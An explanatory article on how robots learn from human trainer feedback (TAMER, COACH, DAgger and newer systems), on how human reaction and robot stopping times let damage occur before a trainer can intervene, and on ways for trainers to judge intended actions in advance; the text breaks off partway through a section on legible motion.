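# Human confirmation and oversight when robots learn from trainer feedback

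## How does a person train a robot by giving feedback?

In robot learning from human feedback, a robot improves at a task because a person, called the trainer, watches it and responds. The trainer may press a button for good or bad, say "further left", push the robot's arm back into line or take the controls. A learning program uses each response to change what the robot does next time. The trainer writes no code and need not be an engineer. This is much of the method's appeal, because a robot in somebody's kitchen will meet situations that its makers did not foresee. But most feedback comes after the robot has moved, so the robot can hit people or objects while it is learning.

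*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) traces the earliest interactive methods to the clicker that trainers use to mark good behaviour in dogs and other animals. Ordinary users cannot yet teach a robot as naturally as they would teach a pet, a child or a junior colleague, according to *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues).

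### A cleaning robot and a vase

Suppose a cleaning robot is in a living room, with a patch of dirt on the far side of a vase. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the robot's position, the direction it faces, and the locations of the dirt and the vase. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as drive forward or turn left. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores what just happened. A designer might set it at +1 for reaching the dirt and −10 for knocking over the vase.

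A reward covers a single step, but a robot also has to consider what happens later. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Suppose the short route runs so close to the vase that the robot knocks it over one time in five and reaches the dirt the other four. If reaching the dirt earns +1 and knocking over the vase earns −10, the short route's Q-value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. The long route always succeeds but takes more time, so its Q-value might be +0.6, which is still higher.

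In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program discovers such values by trial and error, and a real robot could break many vases in the process. Somebody also has to write the reward function, which Celemin and colleagues point out is difficult to design. A trainer's judgement can replace the reward function.

### Kinds of feedback, and when they come

| Signal | What the trainer does | When |
|---|---|---|
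| Demonstration | Steers the robot round the vase by remote control | Usually before the robot acts on its own |
| Guidance | Points out the left-hand route while the robot waits in the doorway | Before the action |
| Takeover | Seizes the controls as the robot heads for the vase | During the action |
| Correction | Tells the robot that it should have gone further left | During or after the action |
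| Evaluative feedback | Presses "good" or "bad" | After the action |
| Ranking | Picks the better of two runs | After both runs |

In *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens distinguishes guidance from feedback mainly by timing. Guidance gives the robot information before it acts, while feedback gives it information afterward. People mix praise for what the robot has done with encouragement for what they hope it will do next, so a program that treats both as reward will misinterpret some of these signals.

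The signals also differ in how much effort and skill they require from the trainer. Evaluative feedback takes one press and no skill at the task, but the robot must find the better action by itself. The trainer may also need many more presses to undo a mistaken "bad". A correction carries more information, provided the trainer can spot the error and knows how to fix it. A demonstration requires a trainer who can do the whole job, and it shows the robot only the situations that came up.

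Untrained people seem to think in these categories without being taught them. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One was a cleaning robot among vases, and the other was an arm pushing a box of medication across a table. When asked an open question about how they would help, participants suggested evaluative feedback, corrections and demonstrations. They also suggested things that few teaching interfaces accept, such as giving the robot a map, fitting it with a better sensor, having fewer vases, or deliberately keeping quiet to see what it would do. Participants could not intervene, so their answers show what people would like to do, not how they behave with a moving robot.

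### TAMER: a model of the trainer's approval

When a trainer presses "bad", the robot has often just taken more than one action. Working out which one the trainer meant is the *credit assignment* problem. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed from the late 2000s, is the classic solution for human feedback. It assumes that the trainer has already weighed the long-term consequences when judging an action, so the program need not add up future rewards. It also assumes that the signal is delayed only by the time the trainer takes to form a judgement and press the button.

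The program first divides the credit for each press among the robot's recent actions. The usual setting treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds from action to press as equally likely. If the robot switched from turning to driving half a second before the press, half of that window falls on the turn and half on the drive, so each gets half the credit. The program adds each state and action, with its share of approval, to a growing list of examples. It then fits a model to the list, R̂(s, a), that predicts how much approval action *a* would earn in state *s*. In each new state, the robot takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

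The robot does no planning and hardly any deliberate experimenting, because the trainer can punish it until it tries something else. MacGlashan, Ho and others have noted that a program that tries to accumulate praise can fall into loops. For example, if the cleaning robot earns praise for turning towards the dirt, it turns away and back again to earn more. A robot that considers only the next press has no reason to do that. However, its trainer must teach the right action in each kind of situation and cannot simply reward it for reaching the goal.

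In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled social robot at MIT. Nexi could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still, and its state was just the distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1, another for −1, a third that switched learning on and off, and a fourth that stopped learning and froze the robot to avoid collisions. The program predicted approval for an action by averaging the approval Nexi had earned for it in the most similar earlier situations, then shrank the prediction towards zero the less similar those situations were.

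The robot Nexi learned five behaviours: going to the object, stopping at conversational distance from it, looking away from it, throwing a "tantrum" when it was out of reach, and moving away as if the object were repelling it from behind. The first took 27.3 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each, partly because the trainer by then had half a day's more practice and a better strategy.

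Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer was judging something other than what the program was responding to. Nexi needed a moment to speed up after choosing an action, so the program could apply feedback meant for the old movement to the new one. The researchers therefore lengthened each action to 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. The most common failure occurred when the object left the view of the tracking cameras. The program kept using the object's last known position, and the trainer, unaware of this, judged the robot by where the object actually was, a problem the researchers fixed with an alarm. The robot moved at no more than 7.5 centimetres per second and the first author was the only trainer, so the trial shows that the method can work on a physical robot but gives little evidence of how well other people could train it. Knox and colleagues planned to let the trainer judge intended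 actions before the robot took them.

### COACH: praise relative to what the robot usually does

TAMER treats approval as a fixed property of an action in a state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants trained the dog to cross a grid without walking through certain cells. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider that ran from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock (coded as +50 to −50). In the third round, every participant saw the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden cells but took a detour. On average, participants gave the dog's first step 9.8 if it had behaved badly until then, −18.3 if it had been mediocre all along, and −10.8 if it had been good. Hilpert and colleagues also found, from participants' written answers, that people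 judged a robot partly against its own earlier attempts.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds this in. It treats the trainer's signal as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions in that state, weighted by how often the current policy chooses each. In the vase example, V is about −1.2 while the robot nearly always takes the short route. The long way round has a Q-value of 0.6, so its advantage is 0.6 − (−1.2) = +1.8, and it deserves praise. Later the robot learns to curve round the vase, which is worth +0.9. Once it nearly always does this, V is about 0.9 and the advantage of the long way falls to −0.3. A trainer can therefore praise the long way at first and criticize it later without being inconsistent.

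COACH keeps no model of approval. Each signal *f* changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action and α sets the size of the change. A positive signal makes the action more likely, a negative one less likely, and silence changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that this process converges to a local optimum, on condition that the feedback really equals the advantage. A human trainer can only guess at the policy from watching the robot, so the proof is more of a motivation than a guarantee.

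COACH was then used to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a trainer who presses a button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late is responding to a decision made 6 to 24 decisions ago. COACH counts back six decisions and then spreads the feedback over older ones, giving less weight to the oldest. For an ordinary +1 or −1, the weight drops to about a fifth for decisions one second further back. For a special +4, it is still around 70% for decisions two minutes further back, so one press can reward a whole sequence of actions.

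The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time to check the result. The three simple ones were following a ball, keeping its distance from it, and hiding from it. The trainer taught the other two in parts. For one, the trainer taught the robot to approach and turn away from a ball and a cylinder separately, and the robot then moved back and forth between them. For the other, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and rewarded the whole trip with a +4. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the others. It also forgot what it had learned. After many quick presses had taught it to stay put, one more "good" counted as a lower score than the earlier presses combined, and the robot drove off.

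That is a flaw in TAMER, but the comparison somewhat favors COACH. One of the co-authors did the training, using the strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, and the results are qualitative.

### DAgger: let the learner drive, then label

With evaluative feedback, the robot must find the right action itself, whereas an expert can supply it directly. A robot that only copies recorded demonstrations can fail in situations they don't cover. A careful driver, for example, never shows it what to do when it is already ten centimetres from a vase. If a small copying error takes the robot there, it has no example to follow, and its next error is larger. DAgger (short for data aggregation), from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), addresses this by collecting data in the situations the learner itself reaches. In each round, the current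 policy runs, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program adds those corrections to the data and retrains. The expert's actions mostly control the machine in the early rounds, and their share then falls to zero. The original tests used a human expert for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. Celemin and colleagues judge that, at the speeds at which robots make decisions, step-by-step labelling is often unfeasible for people and prone to wrong labels. Many later versions ask for labels only in risky states, or let the trainer take over and learn from the intervention.

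### Live training and stored ratings

A person can also rate behaviour without being near the robot. In a 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues, which Celemin and colleagues describe, people compare replayed clips on a screen. The program fits a reward function to their choices and then practises against that function. Raters can answer slowly without disrupting the training. But the practice takes millions of steps, and researchers have tested such methods mainly in simulation.

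In live training, each signal changes what the trainer sees next, so the trainer can notice a misunderstanding and correct it immediately. Broekens points out that learning and performing are then no longer separate phases, so the robot acts on a policy that is only partly trained. Baraka and colleagues argue that enthusiasm for huge stores of pre-collected data has pushed live teaching aside, and that this has hurt the field. They openly advocate live teaching, but the newest systems do seem to have needed more than stored data.

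### How people train robots now

Those systems mostly start from a policy that is already competent. A typical one is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A person then fixes what still goes wrong when the robot works in a real room, more often by correcting it or taking over than by pressing "good" or "bad". *Value as Memory* (2026) describes operators who step in when a deployed policy is uncertain or failing, in some systems across a whole fleet of robots. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person watches the robot and gives it sparse steering hints, which the software turns into detailed movements. The better steered runs then become training data, as in DAgger.

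*BEE* (2026) assumes that unrestricted trial and error is impractical on a real robot, and that human corrections are reliable in some directions of movement and variable in others. The program therefore learns to predict how a person would correct a proposed action, and how consistent the correction would be in each direction. This is loosely related to TAMER's model of approval. With equal amounts of online data, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods. It also needed the least human intervention on all three real tasks.

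Feedback took effect at once with Nexi and the TurtleBot, but it can take longer in other systems. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), learning continues while the robot works, but the robot receives the updated policy only between attempts at the task. A person who takes over partway through can save that attempt, but the robot keeps running the policy that made the takeover necessary until the attempt ends.

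## Why can damage happen before the trainer responds?

When a robot arm swings the wrong way, the trainer has to notice the movement, decide that it is dangerous and press the stop button. The controller must then process the signal, and the brakes must stop the arm. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, treated the time to stop a robot as the combined result of these five delays. He was writing about people who maintain industrial robots, and he wanted to keep the *overrun distance* short, which is how far the robot travels between the start of an unwanted movement and its full stop. If the overrun is longer than the gap between the arm and a person, the arm hits the person. Even a slow arm can crush someone against a wall or a machine.

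A trainer takes as long to react with "bad" as with "stop", and pressing "bad" doesn't necessarily halt the movement in progress.

### Noticing, deciding and reaching

Much of the research on this delay dates from the 1980s, when programming an industrial robot often meant standing close to the arm and steering it through the job with a hand-held control box called a teach pendant. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided the human response time T into perception, decision and hand movement. (Etherton worked at NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.)

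T = Tp + Td + Tm

Perception usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the movement is hard to see. The proposed formula is

Tp = I + K · e^−(λ − δ)

where λ measures how easy the movement is to see, and δ is the lowest λ at which a person can see it at all. I is the fastest possible perception, perhaps 50 milliseconds, and I + K is the slowest, perhaps 300. The arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background and the person's other work all affect λ. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, a longer report on the same model, give the example of an operator facing away from the robot, who has no reasonable chance of seeing the movement.

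For the decision, the model uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise. The signal here is a dangerous movement, and the noise is the robot's ordinary movement. A person can miss a dangerous movement or stop a harmless one, and the right balance depends on how much each mistake costs. Ideally, they press stop once what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one:

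β = (1 − p)/p × (a − c)/(d − b)

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous. The other letters are payoffs, with losses counted as negative: *a* for leaving a safe movement alone, *b* for missing a dangerous one, *c* for stopping a safe one and *d* for stopping a dangerous one.

Suppose a mistake about a dangerous movement is 100 times as bad as a mistake about a safe one. If one movement in ten is dangerous, β is 9 × 1/100 = 0.09, and the person should press on a slight suspicion. If one in a thousand is dangerous, β is about 10, and the person should wait for strong evidence. As a robot gets better at its task, dangerous movements become rarer, so even an ideal trainer will press less readily and miss a larger share of those that remain.

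Real people choose less extreme thresholds than this. The model corrects for this with x = mβ + (1 − m), where *m* runs from 0 for someone who ignores the odds and the costs to 1 for someone who follows them exactly. A person with *m* = 0.5 would use a threshold of about 0.55 instead of 0.09, and so wait for evidence six times as strong. Helander and colleagues add that workers under pressure to keep a production line moving may set the threshold too high.

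The pressure does not have to come from an employer. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a session in which dancers moved with robots while other people watched with a hand over a red stop button. One of the watchers shut her robot down. She said afterwards that she had worried about interrupting a dancer who was having a great time and hadn't been sure she had pressed the button properly.

The time to reach the button follows Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

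Tm = k · log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from hand to button, S is the size of the button, and *k* is between 70 and 120 milliseconds. With *k* at 100 milliseconds, a hand takes about 0.13 seconds to reach a 2.5-centimetre button from 5 centimetres away, and about 0.4 seconds from 40 centimetres away.

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured hand movement time separately. Twelve men held a dummy pendant and watched a robot repeat a task, with an erratic movement added at random. Their hand movements took from 0.110 seconds for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a small one on its left side. The men had practised 20 stops beforehand and were already touching the pendant, so these times are close to the best case. At a welding plant that Helander and Karwan visited, operators cleaned the robot's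 welding tip about 30 times a day from a position where they could not reach the emergency stop.

The trainer's total response time has to be shorter than the time the arm takes to arrive, which is the distance divided by the speed. A cleaning robot 10 centimetres from a vase and moving at 25 centimetres per second reaches it in 0.4 seconds. The trainer can fail by pressing too late or by deciding not to press, and the model adds the two probabilities to get the overall risk. Helander and colleagues offered the model as a framework for experiments, and most of its coefficients still needed measuring.

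### The robot's own stopping time

Delays vary more between machines than between people. Standard Bots' *Safety*, from the manual for the company's RO1 robot arm, gives a worst case of 600 milliseconds for an ordinary emergency stop. If the operator presses stop on a tablet or in a web browser, the worst case rises to 1,600 milliseconds and depends on the network. A trainer who gives feedback from a laptop may well have the slower stop button in front of them.

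The delay from a wireless stop button also varies. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot with a radio emergency stop, which its developers switched 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through the wall of a building. Under normal conditions the delay was small compared with the variation in people's reaction times, but at worst it was about as long as the human reaction.

Actively holding an arm in position can stop it faster than cutting its power. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a controller that held the arm in its last position stopped it in under 86 milliseconds on average, compared with a reference time of 400 milliseconds for disconnecting the power. Humanoids can take much longer to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports mechanical stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0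 seconds, timed from video. The worst-case time from a light curtain detecting someone to the robot stopping was about 1.1 seconds, which includes no human reaction time.

### Experiments with unexpected movements

In a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, which Helander and Karwan describe, people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. The eleven subjects, seven of them male students, took an average of 0.53 seconds to stop the arm by letting go of the button. Two standard deviations above that average was 1.42 seconds, in which time an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels 19.8 centimetres. The researchers reckoned that people teaching a robot keep their faces 20 to 30 centimetres away to see the work clearly, so at that speed almost anyone who tried to stop the arm would do so before it reached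 their face. Japan's safety guidance adopted 14 centimetres per second for teaching.

American and international standards set a speed limit of 25 centimetres per second, which Helander and Karwan call "clearly arbitrary". If the trainer takes 1.42 seconds to respond, an arm moving at that speed travels 35.5 centimetres in the meantime.

Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. The arm moved back and forth between a start and a target position 20 to 30 times. On three of those trips, chosen at random, it went past the target, and the men had to hit a large button when it did.

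| Arm speed | Average overrun | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 6 cm | about 0.40 s |
| 25 cm/s | about 7.5 cm | about 0.31 s |
| 45 cm/s | 10.9 cm | about 0.25 s |

Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun, because the men noticed the faster movement sooner. The response times are roughly the overrun divided by the speed, so they seem to include any time the arm took to stop. But the men knew exactly where the arm should have stopped, had practised beforehand and had little else to do. About one trip in eight went wrong, so they had good reason to stay alert.

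*A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested people under harder conditions. Five students and four industrial workers monitored a robot while doing another task. Beauchamp varied the arm's speed, the difficulty of the other task, the lighting, the noise, the contrast between the arm and its background, and where in the field of view the unexpected movement began. Overrun increased with the arm's speed and the difficulty of the other task. It was also longer in very dim light (10 lux) and when the movement began at the edge of the person's vision. Above 100 lux, brighter light made no difference. Poor light and low contrast seemed to matter more at higher speeds.

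Beauchamp used these results to build a statistical model to predict overrun. He argued for a speed limit of 17 centimetres per second instead of 25 for people working near robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the robot when the person lets go. He assumed that nobody would come closer to the robot than 20 to 30 centimetres, in which case the lower limit leaves a greater margin.

People may not keep the assumed distance from a slower arm, which could reduce its safety advantage. At the welding plant, operators reprogramming the robot stood about 25 to 50 centimetres from the nozzle. But Helander and Karwan also describe a laboratory test by Nagamachi in which people stood at what they judged to be the closest safe distance from an approaching arm. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second. At 14 centimetres per second it was 1.3 centimetres,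 which leaves less than a tenth of a second to respond. Helander and Karwan warn that these were students in a university laboratory, and that people at work might be more careful.

All these delays apply only if the person responds. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that the bigger problem may be that technicians don't notice the movement at all, because their work takes up so much of their attention. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision Cost* set out to count missed movements as well as measure overrun, with nine male volunteers in their twenties. Figures for misses are much harder to find than figures for delay, and the whole field was small. Beauchamp and Stobbe's 1995 *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* found only eleven experimental studies of human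 performance around robots.

People can sometimes see a mistake coming. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people's faces reacted to a robot's errors an average of 0.02 seconds before the moment researchers marked as the start of the error. The standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so a reaction could easily come a couple of seconds early or late. A facial reaction also doesn't stop a robot by itself, and the program that read the faces took about six seconds to detect an error.

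### How far the robot travels

A simple upper bound on the overrun is

overrun = speed × (human response time + stopping time)

Suppose the trainer takes 0.7 seconds to respond and the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop. If the arm kept its full speed for those 1.3 seconds, it would travel about 0.33 metres at 0.25 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it would travel 1.3 metres, far enough to sweep everything off a kitchen table. The true distance is usually shorter because robots slow down as they brake.

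The 0.6 seconds is Standard Bots' worst case for an ordinary emergency stop. The 0.7 seconds is an assumption, so the other rows in the table use Sugimoto's times for the human part.

| Human response | Stopping time | Overrun at 0.25 m/s | Overrun at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s (assumed) | 0.6 s (emergency stop, worst case) | 0.33 m | 1.30 m |
| 0.53 s (average) | 0.086 s (controlled stop) | 0.15 m | 0.62 m |
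| 0.53 s (average) | 0.6 s (emergency stop, worst case) | 0.28 m | 1.13 m |
| 0.53 s (average) | 1.0 s (humanoid, slowest) | 0.38 m | 1.53 m |
| 0.53 s (average) | 1.6 s (stop from a tablet, worst case) | 0.53 m | 2.13 m |
| 1.42 s (slow) | 0.6 s (emergency stop, worst case) | 0.51 m | 2.02 m |

The human times come from an experiment on teaching at slow speeds. People may respond somewhat faster to a fast arm, as they did in the pilot experiment, so the last column is probably pessimistic. For comparison, MIT's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* found that people need 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a hazard after a single glance at the road.

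Some learning robots move slowly enough that the trainer's delay matters little. Nexi, at 7.5 centimetres per second, would travel about 10 centimetres in 1.3 seconds. The tip of Standard Bots' arm has a default speed limit of 0.75 metres per second, and at that speed it would travel nearly a metre in the same time.

### What learning adds

The people in the pilot experiment knew where the arm was supposed to stop. A trainer often doesn't know what movement to expect, because a robot that is still learning has no settled way of doing the task. A strange movement could be the start of an accident or of a better route around the vase. In the 1987 model's terms, dangerous and safe movements look more alike, so the trainer must either stop more good attempts or miss more bad ones.

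Many learning programs also *explore*, meaning they deliberately try actions other than the one that currently looks best. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020), Moreira, Rivas and colleagues trained a simulated arm to sort objects with advice from a person. The program first took 900 random actions to collect experience. The trainer chose the next 100, and then the arm acted on its own, still taking some random actions. Random movements do no damage in a simulation, but a real arm trained this way would make 900 of them before the trainer chose a single action. TAMER explores far less, but a robot at the start of TAMER training still hasn't learned what its trainer wants.

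An unexpected robot movement can also make the trainer move involuntarily, which can itself be dangerous. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) reports a study of 29 people on how a robot's motion affects the chance that someone near it moves this way. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a robot arm in virtual reality, and their ratings of surprise and fear rose with the arm's speed.

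Finally, the robot keeps acting while the trainer responds. The TurtleBot that learned with COACH made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make about 21 decisions during a 0.7-second response and 43 during a 1.42-second one. The delay also hurts learning. Suppose the robot heads for the vase, then swerves away a third of a second before the trainer's "bad" arrives. COACH applies feedback starting from the action taken 0.2 seconds earlier, so some of the punishment falls on the swerve. TAMER applies feedback to actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so if the trainer took 1.42 seconds to respond, all of the punishment would go to actions after the one the trainer meant to punish, and those may have been good.

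### Undoing a bad action

A robot could treat disapproval as an instruction to undo its last action, but this would only work for some mistakes. If the cleaning robot has gone down the wrong side of the sofa, it can drive back, and a late "bad" wastes only a few seconds. Moreira and colleagues discuss an earlier system in which an adviser could undo the learner's actions in a game. They object that this isn't always feasible with a robot, because the robot might break something.

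Unlike a game program, which can reload an earlier position, a robot can only perform another action, which may not lead back to where it was. A situation that the robot cannot undo by its own actions is an *irreversible state*. Neither a robot arm nor a person can restore a smashed vase, but whether a state is irreversible depends partly on the robot. An arm that pushes a box of medication off a table may be unable to reach the floor, although a person could easily pick the box up.

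Delay makes an action harder to undo even when the state is reversible. If the signal comes 21 decisions late, reversing only the last decision achieves almost nothing, and reversing all 21 means backing along a path that a person or a pet may have since entered. The reversal can also cause the damage if, for example, the arm has tipped the vase and is now the only thing holding it up, because pulling the arm back will let the vase fall.

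### Accidents with ordinary industrial robots

Injuries are better documented for industrial robots that repeat a fixed program. These robots were not learning from a trainer, so their accident figures are a poor guide to how often a learning robot would hurt someone, but they help show when people get hurt. Beauchamp and Stobbe found that the risk was greatest during programming and maintenance, when a person is within the arm's reach, and that the accidents often involved an unexpected movement after an equipment failure or a human error. A programmer standing beside the arm is the closest factory equivalent of a trainer.

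The accident figures are old and the counts are small. Helander and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found 15 accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one for every 45 years of robot operation. Industrial presses, previously the most hazardous machines, had one for every 50 years. Collins counted two robot-related deaths in the United States by the late 1980s and ten in Japan by the end of 1987.

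*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* reports that 27 of 36 people injured in Sweden were adjusting, repairing or programming a robot. Helander and Karwan describe what appear to be the same 36 cases, but more cautiously, because 28 involved "manual manipulators" that mainly moved material. The welding plant they visited had recorded no accidents, but it had one close call when the power failed during programming and the arm suddenly dropped.

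### Damage while a robot is learning

Records of damage during real-world learning are sparse, and most concern the robot itself. The best figures come from *ROBEL* (2019), which describes a set of low-cost robots for learning experiments. At one site, 19 of 150 motors broke in 9,000 hours of training, and at the other, 10 of 40 broke in 5,000 hours, or about one motor every 500 hours at each site. These figures include the period when the researchers were still developing the robots, and the paper describes the finished version as much more reliable.

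In *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (2024), a soft robot learned by trial and error in increasingly long sessions. The hardware failed during the last one, after 7.25 days of total operation. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking robot designed to survive random exploration, with strong motors and joints that keep its legs from colliding with each other. Learning still gradually wore holes in its feet. Even a trainer who reacted instantly would have had trouble preventing this wear, because no single step caused it.

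Falls are another source of damage. The program in *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces falls while a four-legged robot learns to walk, but so far only in simulation. The paper states that the program does not replace human supervision or emergency stops.

These robots learned from rewards, with no trainer giving feedback, and none of the four papers describes an injured person. The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence that live training is safe, because researchers tend to use small or slow robots for such work, and Nexi's trainer could freeze it with a button. A heavier, faster arm in a home kitchen could more easily do harm, and its trainer would probably have less practice at stopping it.

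## Can a trainer judge an action before the robot performs it?

If a trainer could reject an action before the robot started it, the trainer's reaction time would matter much less. Trainers already try to do this, even when the software doesn't let them.

### Rewards for actions that have not happened yet

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people play Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. Players used the mouse to send Sophie a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The researchers described these rewards as feedback and explained that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

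Many players still used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object she had just used. The clearest evidence is that 15 players gave positive rewards to an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf in front of her. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the reward made sense only as a hint to use it next. Some players said afterwards that they hadn't understood what object rewards did, so a few of these clicks may have been guesses, but many said they had been pointing out the next object to use.

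Sophie's learning program could not take the hint. It used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of each action's Q-value and adjusts it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available in that state. The constants are the game's settings. The program treated every reward as feedback on the last action, regardless of which object the player had clicked.

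Suppose all the estimates start at zero. Sophie picks up the spoon and puts it down again, and the player sends +1 for the empty bowl, meaning "take that next". The program credits putting down the spoon, and the estimate for that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie picks up the spoon, the estimate for picking it up rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.07, because an apparently good action is now available. The estimate for picking up the bowl is still zero, so the hint has made Sophie more likely to pick up the spoon and put it down again. TAMER would make a similar mistake, because it also credits each press to actions that the robot has already started.

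On average, 69.8% of the players' rewards were positive. Most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped giving negative rewards because she didn't visibly react to them.

One solution is to separate hints from rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal later let trainers give both rewards and advice about actions, which further improved the learner's performance, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

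### Announcing the next action

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, noticed the same habit in people who were trying out TAMER. They compare it to shouting at a dog that is inching towards a steak but hasn't yet taken it. They redesigned TAMER so that the robot Nexi would announce its next planned action, such as "left", while still performing the current one. The trainer had two buttons to approve or disapprove of what Nexi had done, and two more for the action it had just announced.

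Suppose the cleaning robot is turning towards the vase and says "forward" to announce its next action. The trainer presses the negative button for intended actions. The program predicts the state the robot will be in when the turn ends, pairs that state with "forward", and records the disapproval. It stores this example with the ratings of past actions and fits one model of approval to all of them. The robot can therefore learn not to drive at vases without ever hitting one.

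Pressing this button lowers the approval that the program predicts for driving forward, but it isn't a veto. The robot may still drive forward if the program predicts even less approval for every other action. The trainer also has to hear the word and respond before the current action ends. With the 1.5- or 2.5-second actions of the later Nexi trials, a word that took half a second to say would leave one or two seconds to respond, which is enough for most people who are paying attention.

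Knox and colleagues expected the new version to be a powerful improvement on ordinary TAMER. They proposed an experiment to compare the two but reported no results. Their 2013 paper on training Nexi still described feedback on intended actions as a plan, and no later comparison seems to have appeared. The support for the idea is therefore the reasoning behind it and the evidence that people give such feedback anyway.

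Spoken announcements also suit only some robots. Nexi had five actions, each with an obvious name. A TurtleBot that makes 30 decisions a second could not announce each one, and a trainer who hears "forward" can't tell whether the robot will clear the vase by a metre or a centimetre.

### Gaze and speed

A robot can also show its intention by looking towards what it is about to act on. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a later study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which learners did this and people gave them more informative rewards.

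Huang and colleagues tested gaze with a PR2, a large two-armed robot. Seventeen students taught it by demonstration to sort objects into bins. Whenever a student picked up an object, the robot turned its head towards the bin where it expected the object to go, so the student could see from a wrong guess what the robot had yet to learn. Nobody told the students what the head movements meant, and only nine worked it out. The others thought the robot was watching where objects came from or nodding.

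The robot learned better from those nine students when it used gaze, but not from the other eight. Everyone taught without gaze first, so practice might explain some of the improvement, although the eight who misread the gaze had the same practice. The robot also moved its head more slowly when it was less sure of its guess, and almost nobody noticed. Trainers may need a short explanation before gaze helps them much, and a change of speed is a poor signal of uncertainty.

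### Legible motion

A robot's movement can show where it is going. Researchers call a movement *legible* if someone who doesn't know the robot's goal can work it out quickly, and *predictable* if it is what people would expect once they know the goal. The shortest path is usually predictable. But if two objects lie in almost the same direction, the shortest paths to them look alike, and the robot has to swing slightly wide to show which one it is heading for.

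*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses a common measure of legibility, from Dragan and colleagues:

legibility = ∫ P(goal | path so far) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

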